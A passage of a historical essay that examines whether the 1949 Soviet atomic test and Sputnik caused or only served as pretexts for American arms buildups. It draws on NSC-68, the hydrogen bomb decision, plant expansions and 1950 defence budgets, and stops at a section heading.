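# The Soviet Atomic Test and Sputnik as Causes or Pretexts of the Cold War Arms Buildup

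## The two shocks, the buildups that followed, and four questions to ask of them

Between 1949 and the early 1960s, the United States twice rapidly enlarged its arsenal and armed forces, each time after a Soviet technical success that alarmed Americans. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and launched Sputnik, the world's first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Popular accounts often say these events caused the buildups. Many historians answer that officials had already planned the weapons, that the shocks only sped up the work or helped justify it, and that the large spending increase of 1950 came from the Korean War. The argument has recently drawn interest in discussions of AI, where some writers expect one dramatic event to change the race to build advanced AI.

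In this debate, a shock is a sudden public event that reveals a rival's capability or a danger. A buildup is a sustained rise in weapons, forces or military spending. A plan for such a rise is not yet a buildup, and much of the disagreement depends on that difference.

### From atomic monopoly to missile gap

Only the United States had atomic bombs from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Backed by that monopoly, the government made commitments around the world on a military budget that *Pretexts and US Foreign Policy* (Gibbs, 2004) puts at about $14 billion a year on the eve of the Korean War.

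On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman responded with two orders. According to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, to "continue its work" on every kind of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb draws much of its energy from fusion and can be about a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. Truman also told the secretaries of state and defence to re-examine American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability". The phrase appears in the opening lines of the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), usually written NSC-68, the secret paper that resulted from the review. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the drafting, and Truman received the paper on 7 April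 1950. It called for a rapid military buildup but gave no cost estimate, so Truman asked for one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. On 25 June North Korea invaded South Korea. Truman sent troops, and the defence budget roughly tripled.

In September 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower gave top national priority to Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet Union successfully flew an ICBM in August 1957, and six weeks later a rocket of the same family put Sputnik into orbit. From then until 1961 many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in ICBMs that did not exist. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and, once president, ordered a further buildup of missiles and conventional forces.

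The dates alone fit neither the view that the two shocks simply caused the buildups nor the view that they were only pretexts. The Atlas missile had its priority two years before Sputnik flew, and NSC-68 went unfunded for eleven weeks, until the Korean War began. But Truman ordered the review that produced NSC-68 expressly because of the Soviet bomb.

### Who was surprised

The Soviet government did not announce its 1949 test, and probably did not know that the Americans could detect one. Burr (2009) has reconstructed how they did it. On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters designed to catch radioactive dust, and a Geiger counter found traces on them. This was the 112th alert from a detection network that had been in routine operation only since the spring. The previous 111 had all come from natural events such as earthquakes. On 9 September the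 director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, handed Truman a cautious report of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific (Burr, 2019). More planes collected air samples, the British flew their own sampling missions, and the Navy tested rainwater it had been gathering in Alaska and Washington. Air Force specialists concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. Truman told the public on 23 September.

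The news badly embarrassed the CIA. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that the agency first estimated, in October 1946, that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and that further analysis made the forecast less accurate. Hillenkoetter's memorandum to Truman of July 1948, the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and described mid-1950 as "remotely possible". Analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the explosion. They gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, when other parts of the government already had debris from the bomb in their laboratories.

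The analysts erred mostly by underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. They trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, over a report from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. The source reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium helps to separate uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Hillenkoetter later told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", which is defensible only if one counts from mid-1950, a date he had described as remote in his own memorandum.

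Others had been further off. Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, expected the monopoly to last 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American feat, according to War on the Rocks. In his public announcement, though, Truman said that the spread of atomic weapons to other nations "was to be expected" (Truman Library, 1949). Most officials had expected a Soviet bomb eventually but were surprised by how soon it came.

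Sputnik surprised different people. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, trace a run of warnings that began in 1954. A national estimate of December 1955 said the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and another, of March 1957, moved the date up to 1957. The Soviets had announced in 1955 that they meant to launch one. The CIA did not know the day. Intelligence officers call a forecast that something is coming strategic warning, and a forecast of when it will come tactical warning. Eisenhower had plenty of the first and almost none of the second. Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, which has an interest in showing that the agency was right, but the dated estimates support them. They also quote a 1958 internal review conceding that the agency had said the Soviets could launch in 1957 but had never said that they would.

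Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota". His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, remembered him calling a Soviet satellite "not anything I haven't been worrying about for three years or more". The press and most of Congress had seen none of the estimates. Public alarm may also have built up more slowly than is commonly believed. SpaceNews reported that the space historian Roger Launius doubts the launch itself shocked Americans. In Space.com's *Sputnik Moments*, he says the real concern came after three events: Sputnik, a second satellite carrying a dog, and the explosion of the American Vanguard rocket on live television on 6 December.

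Policymakers learned something new from the Soviet test in 1949, but public interest in it soon faded. Eisenhower learned rather little from Sputnik in 1957, so if it changed American policy, it must have done so largely through pressure from voters, newspapers and Congress that limited what he could refuse.

### Four versions of the historians' claim

"The shock did not really cause the buildup" can mean several things, and historians who agree on the slogan may disagree on the substance. From the weakest role for the shock to the strongest, the versions are these:

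- The shock was a mere pretext. The same buildup would have come at about the same time without it.
- The shock was an accelerant: it brought forward or enlarged something already under way.
- The shock was needed but not enough. Without it there would have been no buildup, or a clearly different one, but something else had to happen too.
- The shock changed the direction of policy, and set the government to doing what it had not been going to do.

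Burr makes one of the stronger claims for the Soviet test as a cause. He writes that the loss of the monopoly had "a decisive impact" on American diplomacy and military policy, though he also calls it only one of the stimuli for NSC-68. The historian Samuel Wells argued that the buildup needed two causes. The "hammer blows" of late 1949, chiefly the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China, led officials to write NSC-68, and the Korean War led Truman to approve it. This summary of Wells comes from *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* by Fordham (1997), a critic who thinks that the test changed very little and that Truman chose to rearm before the Korean War.

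Here, a cause is an event without which the buildup would not have happened, or would have clearly differed in size, timing or kind. An accelerant is therefore a weaker kind of cause. A pretext is an event that people cite to justify what they already wanted for other reasons.

An event can be both a pretext for a policy and a cause of it, because "pretext" describes people's motives and "cause" describes what made a difference. Gibbs argues that American leaders have repeatedly decided on a policy first and then waited for an event that would win support for it, which he calls a "pretext of convenience". His best illustration is a remark by McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, about the 1965 attack at Pleiku that preceded the sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Bundy said that "Pleikus are streetcars", meaning that another would be along soon. Gibbs thinks the Korean War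 served the same purpose for NSC-68, whose backers needed to win over a doubtful Congress. Even if he is right about their motives, the war still caused the buildup if Congress would not have paid for it otherwise.

To show that a shock was a mere pretext, then, one has to show that another event would have come along to serve the same purpose. Jervis (1980), in *The Impact of the Korean War on the Cold War*, sees no event on the horizon that could have taken that war's place, and concludes that American policy would have been very different without it.

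The phrase "already planned" causes similar confusion, because a plan can exist for years without approval, and an approved plan can go without money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000) points out that when war broke out in Korea, nobody had carried out NSC-68 or even formally approved it. Full budgets for a later version were ready for Congress only in April 1951, according to the Wilson Center. So officials could have planned the buildup before June 1950, and the war could still have caused it. Defence ministries also produce many plans, most of which come to nothing, so an old memorandum asking for a weapon the country later built is, by itself, weak evidence that the country was already going to build it.

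### Four questions

The way to choose between the versions is to put the same questions to each programme:

1. Had anyone proposed, approved or funded it before the shock?
2. Did its pace, size or kind change afterwards?
3. Would a substitute event have done the same?
4. Did those who decided act on the shock, or did advocates cite it for what they already wanted?

The first question needs a precise answer, because approval comes in degrees. Truman's hydrogen bomb order stopped short of a decision to build, although it sounds like one. His letter of the same day to David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, directed the commission to find out whether such a weapon was technically feasible and left the scale and pace of the work for later (Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files).

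A change after the shock, the subject of the second question, may have another cause. The Communists won in China in the autumn of 1949, around the time that news of the Soviet bomb broke, and by the end of 1950 American troops were fighting Chinese troops.

A substitute event is one that would have had the same effect if the shock had not occurred. For the Soviet test, the obvious candidate is another Soviet test a year or two later. George Kennan, the diplomat who had framed the policy of containing Soviet power, made a similar argument in February 1950. He wrote that the Soviet bomb "adds no new fundamental element to the picture" and that its early arrival did not matter much. If he was right, the test of August 1949 could at most have changed the timing of the American response. But timing can matter a good deal, since a first Soviet test in 1951 would have come after the Korean War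 began, when American military spending was already rising.

For the fourth question, the strongest evidence is someone who had opposed the spending and changed sides because of the shock. Someone who already supported it and argued harder afterwards is weaker evidence. Nitze's worries about military spending dated from the spring of 1949, months before the Soviet test, and Fordham finds no evidence that the test won over any of the officials who wanted to cut the budget. After Sputnik, Senator Stuart Symington called for a "missile czar" and an end to the ceiling on defence spending, but he had long argued that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. A shock may also strengthen one side without changing any official's opinion, by changing what Congress will vote for.

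Budgets supply much of the evidence on the first two questions, but they mislead readers who confuse their stages. In an invented example, a harbour patrol asks in late 1953 for ten boats at $10 million each. This is a proposal, and it provides no money. The president approves six boats and asks Congress for $60 million in the budget for fiscal year (FY) 1955, which under the calendar of the time ran from 1 July 1954 to 30 June 1955. In the summer of 1954 Congress votes an appropriation, which is permission to commit the $60 million to contracts. Outlays are the sums the Treasury pays as the shipyard does the work, here $10 million in FY1955, $30 million in FY1956 and $20 million in FY1957.

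Suppose that smugglers appear in fast boats in October 1954. Someone who looks only at outlays will see spending triple the next year and wrongly attribute the increase to the smugglers. Suppose instead that Congress does react, and votes $40 million that winter for the other four boats. Appropriations for FY1955 rise from $60 million to $100 million, but outlays for the year may hardly move, so someone who looks only at outlays could miss the reaction.

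Figures for the Korean War buildup can confuse the money Congress authorized with the money the government spent. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the $13 billion that Truman had proposed to spend on defence in FY1951 with the $58 billion that it says the country "spent". Actual defence outlays that year were less than half of $58 billion, so the larger figure must be the amount that Congress had permitted the government to commit, much of it for weapons that factories delivered years later.

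## Atomic programme records: what was planned before the Soviet test and what the test added

A country's output of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that goes into atomic bombs, limits how many it can build. The plants that produce this material take years to build, so the records of a buildup begin with plant construction. By the summer of 1949, the American records of a buildup were already fairly extensive. Those for the hydrogen bomb were much sparser, and the Soviet test affected its development far more.

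### The plants: a July proposal and an October signature

On 8 April 1949 Truman approved a production programme for fissile material and bombs. He already knew that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were preparing a larger one, and in May they concluded that they needed far more bombs than the Atomic Energy Commission's plants could supply. *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, a letter of 26 July 1949, calls the larger programme a "sharp acceleration". New plant would cost $300 million on a conservative estimate, running it would add about $60 million a year, and the military wanted to reach the new goals by 1 January 1956. The Soviet test took place 34 days after the letter.

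In the letter, Truman asked for advice but approved nothing. He named Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson and Lilienthal as a special committee. He asked them whether the existing programme would keep the country safe until 1956, how much extra security the money would buy, whether the services could cut something else so that the total budget did not rise, and how the rest of the world would take "so great an acceleration of visible effort". Work started within days. *Tripartite Negotiations Chronology*, a log kept by the State Department official Arneson, records that Acheson discussed the letter with Kennan and others on 2 August and that a working group was due to meet the next day.

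A draft report reached the commissioners on 14 September. Its main conclusion, that many more bombs would make the country safer, came from the Defence Department alone. Neither the State Department's nor the commission's representatives had seen any evidence for it, so the argument was rather weak, at least on paper. By then most of the few people who knew about the radioactive dust over the Pacific believed that the Soviets had tested a bomb, but the secret was so closely guarded that the drafters made only one cryptic reference to it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the commission, says the test had given the proposal "an impressive new argument".

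The expansion consisted of two construction projects. One was K-31, another addition to the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The other was a set of waterworks to cool a new plutonium reactor that the commission had built at Hanford, Washington, but could not yet run. Both match what the chiefs' demand in May had implied. On 28 September Lilienthal told Congress that K-31 would cost up to $350 million and the waterworks up to $30 million. The total is about a quarter more than Truman's July figure, which he had called conservative.

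The shock therefore did not change what the commission proposed to build, but it did lead the staff to look for additions. Gordon Dean, one of the five commissioners, thought the agency was already "in an unusual state of readiness" but warned that the public and Congress would expect specific proposals. On 26 September the division heads produced some, such as speeding up another Oak Ridge addition that was behind schedule and buying more ore from the Belgian Congo. General Kenneth Nichols, who was in charge of the services' atomic weapons work, saw little advantage in moving up the next bomb tests, which he expected in early 1951. The commission was speeding up what it was already doing, partly for show.

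Truman approved the expansion on 19 October, twelve weeks after his letter, but he would not ask Congress for a supplemental appropriation to fund it in the middle of the budget year. The session was about to close, and he thought a last-minute request would be bad tactics and would make the public think the administration was reacting more strongly to the Soviet bomb than it was. The commission had to begin with $30 million from its existing funds.

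The Soviet test was frightening, and Truman had a plan that needed several hundred million dollars, but he chose to keep the two apart. That would be odd if he were using the test as a pretext, because a pretext only works if the president presents it to the people who control the money.

Truman would probably have approved the expansion without the Soviet test. Lilienthal resented the military for shutting the commission out of the reasoning, but he didn't object to the plants, and nobody on the special committee seems to have opposed them. The doubt comes from Truman's own questions in July about the tight budget and offsetting cuts. Without the test, he might have spread the work over a longer period or made the services cut something else to fund it. At most, the shock of the test kept the expansion from being trimmed or delayed, which makes it a mild accelerant.

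### A letter from July, read aloud in September

Senator Brien McMahon chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission for Congress. On 28 September Lilienthal told the committee that the Soviet bomb required greater speed and higher priorities but no change of principle. McMahon did not agree that speeding up the existing programme was enough, and in support he read into the record a letter he had written to Johnson on 14 July, six weeks before the explosion. In it he started from the premise that atomic bombing was now the country's first line of defence, and he was prepared to argue that the nation could never have enough bombs.

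That argument does not depend on a Soviet bomb. Someone who thinks no number of weapons is enough will want more plants whether the enemy has a hundred or none. This is a clear example of an old demand given a new reason, because the date McMahon himself read out shows that the demand came before the Soviet test.

William Borden, the staff director of McMahon's committee, whose ideas had shaped the letter, made a slightly better argument the next morning. In a report that McMahon read to the hearing, Borden guessed that the military had set its production goals without allowing for a Soviet explosion in the summer of 1949. His guess fit the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where an associate director, John Manley, admitted in October that the staff had been assuming a date of 1952. The early test was therefore a real reason to reconsider existing plans. But Borden also complained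 that the country had spent no more than a thirtieth of its military budget on atomic weapons since the war, a complaint he could have made before the test, in July or even in 1948.

People other than the hawks also used the Soviet test to press for what they already wanted. Lilienthal used the same hearings to ask for the repeal of a rule that had long annoyed him, which stopped the commission from starting construction without accurate cost estimates. The commission's scientific advisers hoped that the Soviet success would finally persuade the government to relax its secrecy. Everybody does this after a shock, so we learn little about the shock's effect from finding that an advocate did it. It is more useful to look at who got what they asked for. In the short run McMahon did not. The approval of 19 October disappointed him because it provided so little money.

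### The hydrogen bomb before September 1949

Scientists at Los Alamos had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, since the war. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that seven years of theoretical work on it never had a very high priority and produced no practical result.

The Super was hard to ignite because deuterium, the cheap fusion fuel, burns only at about 400 million degrees, hotter than an atomic bomb gets. The plan was to start the reaction with tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. Nobody knew how much tritium this would take, and the commission could make it only in the reactors that made plutonium. Each gram of tritium took reactor capacity that could have produced 80 to 100 grams of plutonium. Making tritium for a Super therefore meant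 making fewer ordinary atomic bombs, unless the government built new reactors.

In June 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of eminent scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer, reviewed work on the hydrogen bomb and recommended producing ten grams of tritium a year, enough for one modest experiment. Nobody in authority overruled the committee. By early 1949 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues had outlined calculations that might show whether a hydrogen bomb could work, but they had to wait because the computer they needed did not exist yet.

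Los Alamos's own targets are the best evidence of what the Soviet test changed. *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a chapter of a history of the laboratory's hydrogen bomb project, reports them from declassified files.

| | Before the Soviet test | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Target for a hydrogen weapon | about 1958 or 1960 | mid-1952 |
| Tritium wanted | 20 grams by July 1950, with no pressing need for more that year | 40 to 50 grams by the end of 1950, and 250 to 350 grams by late 1951 |
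| New reactors suited to making it | none built or planned | two, which Truman approved in June 1950 |

The dates in the first row may be unreliable. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, gave them in late October 1949 to visiting congressmen who badly wanted a Super, and he made the new date depend on the success of an earlier experiment. The tritium figures are harder to dismiss. Manley and a colleague agreed on the first figure with the reactor operators in May 1949, when they had no one to impress, and Bradbury put the second in a formal programme the following March. The more than tenfold increase in the amount of tritium, the laboratory's scarcest material, shows that its plans had changed.

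### How the Super reached the president

On 29 September, three of the commissioners discussed whether the planned expansion was a big enough response to the Soviet test. The next morning one of them, Lewis Strauss, dictated a memorandum arguing that the United States had lost its absolute superiority and now had only a relative one, which was bound to shrink. He argued that the country needed a "quantum jump" in weapons to regain absolute superiority, and that the Super looked like one.

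Strauss sent his memorandum on the Super to Lilienthal on 5 October and had lunch the same day with Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Souers did not think the president knew that such a weapon was possible. When he checked, Truman seemed to know nothing about it but was immediately interested and wanted Strauss to bring the issue to the White House quickly. This account comes from two men who were both coming to favour the bomb, and Truman may have forgotten a line in an earlier briefing. Still, he had known since April that the chiefs wanted more fissile material from the plants, whereas six weeks after the Soviet test he apparently had to ask what a Super was. If he had not heard of the weapon, he cannot have been planning to build it before the test.

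In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) told the president on 25 November that his own memorandum had "precipitated" the whole discussion. This overstates his role. Borden had called for a hydrogen bomb, carried by a nuclear-powered aeroplane, in the report that McMahon read out on 29 September, the day before Strauss dictated anything. In California, Wendell Latimer, Luis Alvarez and Ernest Lawrence came to the same idea in the first week of October. The three scientists flew to Washington to argue for it, stopping at Los Alamos to see Edward Teller, who had been the Super's chief advocate for years. The timing matters for the causal question because all these people began to act within two weeks of Truman's announcement. Oppenheimer watched them with some irritation. He wrote to a friend that McMahon's committee, "having tried to find something tangible to chew on ever since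 September 23rd", had finally found it. He was not sure that the Super would work, or that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart".

Oppenheimer's advisory committee met at the end of October. Its report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) told the commission that fissile material production was too small and called for more work on small atomic weapons for the battlefield. But all eight members present opposed an all-out effort on the Super. Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, since a bomb with no upper limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge. York stresses that the members' moral objections did not lead them to understate the technical prospects, since they gave a determined effort a "better than even chance of producing the weapon within five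 years".

The commissioners then split three to two against going ahead. They reported their disagreement to Truman on 9 November in a memorandum reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The reasons it gives for a prompt decision are mostly political. McMahon's committee was getting ready to act, and several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". Truman referred the question to Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, whom he had also asked about the plants in July.

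From then on, opinion moved only in favour of the Super. The Joint Chiefs wrote in November that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. Manley claimed that the military had seen no need for one before 23 September. He opposed the Super and was hardly neutral, but if he was right, the shock of the Soviet test had changed the chiefs' minds. Dean's position also hardened. He was open-minded but unconvinced on 30 September, and by 3 November he was firmly against renouncing the Super.

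On 31 January 1950 the three men entered Truman's office at about 12.35 and left before 12.45. Truman told them that the Russians' behaviour left him no choice. He said a quiet study might have been possible if Senator Edwin Johnson had not mentioned the Super on television in November, but there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead. Acheson said that week that pressure from Congress had made delay impractical, and that the continuing Soviet threat and the Communist victory in China made it hard to resist demands for bigger weapons.

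Events in China and a leak therefore added to the pressure from the Soviet test, but without the test most of what followed would have had no trigger. Experts gave about the same advice in October 1949 as in June 1948, which was to go slowly. That advice stood in 1948, but the president overrode it in 1950. The test was a cause of the government's decision, even though Teller, who had wanted the Super for years and plainly used the Soviet bomb as an argument for it, treated it as a pretext.

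Truman's order formally covered only research into whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible, but the work soon went further. On the morning of the decision, Johnson had removed a clause that would have deferred any decision on production. By 10 February the commission had told McMahon's committee that it planned to make more thermonuclear material than the tests required, which stretched the order slightly. Officials had also just learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, had spied for the Soviet Union. The news came too late to affect the decision of 31 January, but it may have added urgency to the work afterwards.

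### Item and George

In the spring of 1951 the United States held a series of nuclear tests at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll. Two of them involved fusion, and York uses these two to distinguish developments that would have happened anyway from those the Soviet bomb caused.

Item was a test of "boosting", in which designers put a little deuterium and tritium inside an ordinary atomic bomb. The explosion makes the mixture fuse, and the fusion releases fast neutrons that split more of the uranium or plutonium before the bomb flies apart. Teller thought boosting could make a weak bomb ten or more times as efficient. The laboratory had scheduled Item before the Soviet test. George used a large atomic explosion to set off a small amount of fusion fuel, to show that a thermonuclear reaction would run at all under ideal conditions. Teller called it a "pilot plant". York describes George as a response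 to the Soviet test and insists that Item was not.

He is right about Item, but the case of George is less clear than he suggests. According to *Making Light of the Light Elements*, the laboratory's weapon development committee discussed the 1951 tests in August 1948, a year before the Soviet bomb, and the two experiments it thought would have to suffice were the booster and a device that later became George. But when Bradbury described the programme to the congressmen in October 1949, they understood its thermonuclear side to consist essentially of the booster. The likeliest reading is that the laboratory kept George on a list of ideas in case someone funded it, and that the Soviet test led someone to do so. The answer to Question 1 from the previous section, about what people had proposed or funded beforehand, is therefore that they had proposed George but done little more.

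The George test became more important than planned because the original Super design proved unworkable. In June 1950, after weeks of work on desk calculators, Ulam's group reported that the Super would probably not ignite even with a prohibitively large amount of tritium. By November Bradbury was telling the commission that early success with this design looked much less likely than before. In early 1951, during the last calculations for George, Teller and Ulam found a different design that did not depend on tritium, in which a small atomic explosion could ignite any amount of fusion fuel. On 1 November 1952 a device called Mike used this design to produce an explosion of ten megatons, equal to ten million tons of TNT.

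Truman had thus ordered a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb design that would not have worked, and the programme happened to lead to one that did. The physicist Hans Bethe called the successful design an accident. Without the Soviet test, the programme would have had less money and less urgency, and the 1951 George test, which prompted the idea behind the successful design, might not have taken place.

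### York's two alternative worlds

In 1975, York worked out, with dates, what would have happened if Truman had taken his advisers' advice. He assumes that the United States gives up the Super in early 1950 but continues work on boosting and better atomic bombs, as Oppenheimer's committee had recommended. He also assumes that the Soviet Union ignores this restraint and at first does exactly what it did in reality.

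In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that drew some of its energy from fusion. It was not a true superbomb, and it was probably no more powerful than the biggest American atomic bomb, a half-megaton device tested in November 1952. In York's reconstruction, the Soviet test would have ended American restraint. The United States would have detected it, seen that it was partly thermonuclear, and started a large crash programme with wider support than the 1950 programme had.

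The actual programme took about 32 months, from the early spring of 1950 to the Mike test. At the same pace, a programme started in August 1953 would have reached that point in April 1956. York thinks it would have gone somewhat faster, because the theorists would have kept working in the meantime, the booster test would have supplied data, and the computers that barely existed in 1950 would have been running properly. He estimates that the first American superbomb would have come between September 1955 and April 1956.

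The two worlds differ only in when the Soviets get a superbomb. In the "worst plausible" one, they test a true superbomb in November 1955, as they actually did, and the two countries get the weapon at more or less the same time. In the "most probable" one, they test it in 1957, 1958 or later, because without the American Mike test they have no evidence that a better design exists and no fallout to analyse. York concludes that neither outcome would have endangered the United States, because going from a prototype to a stock of usable weapons takes years, and the Americans had more production capacity and already had plenty of atomic bombs. He also sees a possibility, with much less than an even chance, that the superbomb might have arrived late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, to do something about it.

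York's own dates imply that the hydrogen bomb was mostly postponable, though readers often take his article as a case that it was avoidable. In his scenario, the Americans would have got their superbomb about three years late, three and a half at most, and because of another Soviet test. That test, in August 1953, is a substitute event as the previous section defined the term. York defends this step by appealing to how the United States always reacts to Soviet technical advances, so his scenario relies on shocks causing programmes.

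The Los Alamos record supports parts of York's counterfactual. Computing was a bottleneck in 1949, so a programme that started later would have moved faster. The successful design did not depend on tritium, so skipping the tritium reactors would not have caused further delay. York's treatment of the invention itself is less convincing. He gives his imaginary programme the results of the Item test, but Teller and Ulam came up with the idea while working on the George test, which York regards as a product of the decision his counterfactual removes. A crash programme in 1953 might have found the right design in months, or it might have spent a year on the unworkable one, as the real programme did.

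A bigger problem is that York leaves out the Korean War. He has American restraint last from January 1950 until August 1953, through the outbreak of the war, China's entry and Truman's declaration of a national emergency in December 1950. McMahon would still have been in the Senate. Henry Smyth, one of the three commissioners who voted against the Super, had wanted to keep the right to reverse the decision within six months or a year. It is hard to believe that the renunciation would have outlasted 1950. If the crash programme had started that December and taken York's 32 months, the American superbomb would have come in August 1953, nine months later than it did and in the same month as the Soviet test that York assumes would have prompted the programme.

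York's question also differs slightly from the one about the shock, because he keeps the Soviet test of 1949 and changes the American response. If the Soviets had instead tested in 1951 or 1952, Truman would not have had a proposal for the Super before him in October 1949, and Los Alamos would have kept working towards its target of 1958 or 1960. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, or the later Soviet test would soon have disrupted that schedule. The August 1949 test therefore probably brought the American hydrogen bomb forward by several months to a few years. That is a serious effect in an arms race, but much smaller than the six to eight years that a simple comparison of the laboratory's targets suggests.

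### The other expansion

On 8 August 1950, six weeks into the Korean War, Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defence Department to study how to increase the output of fissile material at once. They proposed a new uranium enrichment complex, which went to Paducah, Kentucky, and three more reactors at a new site on the Savannah River in South Carolina. The expansion would cost $1.4 billion, about what the United States had spent on all the plants of the wartime bomb project. When Truman approved it on 9 October, American troops were advancing into North Korea and China had not yet entered the war, so he was not acting in panic over a defeat.

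The expansion Truman approved in October 1949, after the Soviet test, was estimated to cost at most $380 million, and he started it with $30 million already in hand. The one he approved almost exactly a year later, after the Korean War began, was estimated to cost nearly four times as much. Both estimates are for building plants, so the comparison is fair, though limited. More projects followed over the next three years, including another enrichment complex in Ohio and two very large reactors at Hanford, bringing the cost of the whole expansion to about $3 billion.

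Korea explains only part of this. The Savannah River project began because of the hydrogen bomb. The commission decided in May 1950 to build two reactors there to make tritium, and Truman approved the money in June. That plan went back, through the order of January 1950, to the Soviet test. The new plants also had to supply two programmes, because without them, making tritium for a Super would have reduced the plutonium available for ordinary bombs. The war added three more reactors at Savannah River, for a total of five. The Paducah complex and the readiness to pay for everything at once can also reasonably be attributed to Korea.

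Some of the Korean expansion had been proposed much earlier. In September 1949 Borden's staff drew up a list of 23 ways to speed up bomb production, including a new reactor site away from Hanford and the return of the du Pont company, which had built the wartime reactors. Truman funded neither in October 1949, but a year later he had approved the site, and du Pont went on to build it. Borden's list shows that officials had "already planned" the expansion only in the weak sense that somebody had asked for parts of it.

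Borden was still not satisfied. He had a new paper, "The Case for Further AEC Expansion", in draft on 16 December 1950, the day Truman declared the national emergency.

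## Defence budget records: NSC-68 before and after the Korean War

From September 1949 to late June 1950, Truman's government knew that the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, but the United States was not yet at war in Korea. The defence budgets it prepared in those months are therefore the clearest evidence of how the Soviet test alone affected general military spending, and they were nearly flat. In the year after the Korean War began, Congress appropriated more than three times as much as Truman had planned to ask for.

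### Ten months under the ceiling

The FY1951 budget was nearly ready when Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. On 15 September, the Defence Department had proposed spending $13.04 billion, and a National Security Council paper dated 29 September gave the year's ceiling as $13 billion. Ojserkis's *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race* reports that the department added about $350 million to its proposal that autumn, and that the president's Bureau of the Budget removed most of it. In January 1950, Truman asked Congress for $12.3 billion for the three services. Congress had authorized almost $14 billion for them the year before, and Truman had refused to spend some of the Air Force's share.

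Poole (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, reports that on 1 March 1950 Secretary of Defence Johnson gave the services a tentative FY1952 ceiling of $12.16 billion, slightly less than he was then requesting for FY1951. Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs agreed that, in planning within this ceiling, they would give the Soviet bomb and the Communist gains in Asia as much weight as the budget allowed. If the Soviet test had been driving the budget, the chiefs would have worked out what the bomb required and then asked for the money.

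The services protested. The Army wanted $221.5 million more to keep its existing forces. The Air Force warned that without another $446 million it would have to shrink from 48 wings, its main combat units, to 42. Eisenhower, then president of Columbia University and recently a Pentagon adviser, told a Senate subcommittee in March that the country should perhaps add $500 million. On 26 April Johnson partly relented and asked Congress for $350 million for aircraft and anti-submarine work, an increase of less than 3 per cent. He warned that he might need to ask for more in later years, citing first the Soviet atomic explosion, then the fall of China, trouble in Southeast Asia and four smaller quarrels with the Soviet bloc. This is the clearest case before the Korean War of an official asking for general defence money because of the test, though the test was only one of his seven reasons.

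Poole also repeats a story that Johnson, after seeing Truman in late April, reportedly told associates that his economy programme was dead and that he and the president had shaken hands on it. Evidence of such an agreement is hard to find in the budget record. On 20 April Truman had written to Johnson that there must be half a billion dollars' worth of material lying about in military stores, some of it probably rusting, which could be used to reduce spending. On 4 May a reporter asked whether the international emergency meant a much larger defence budget. Truman replied that the next one would be smaller, and that "we are not alarmed in any sense of the word". On 1 June Johnson raised the FY1952 ceilings by $40 million for the Army and $25 million for the Navy, but both remained below the FY1951 requests. On 22 June, three days before the invasion of South Korea, Truman said he opposed an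 air force "for which we can't pay".

Congress was slightly more willing to spend. On 20 June a Senate subcommittee recommended nearly $15.6 billion in new authority for FY1951, compared with the $12.8 billion Truman had requested in January. Ojserkis notes that most of the increase was for strategic air power, not for the armies that the State Department wanted. Even if the whole Congress had agreed, Truman might have declined to spend the money, as he had the year before.

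### A strategy paper without a price

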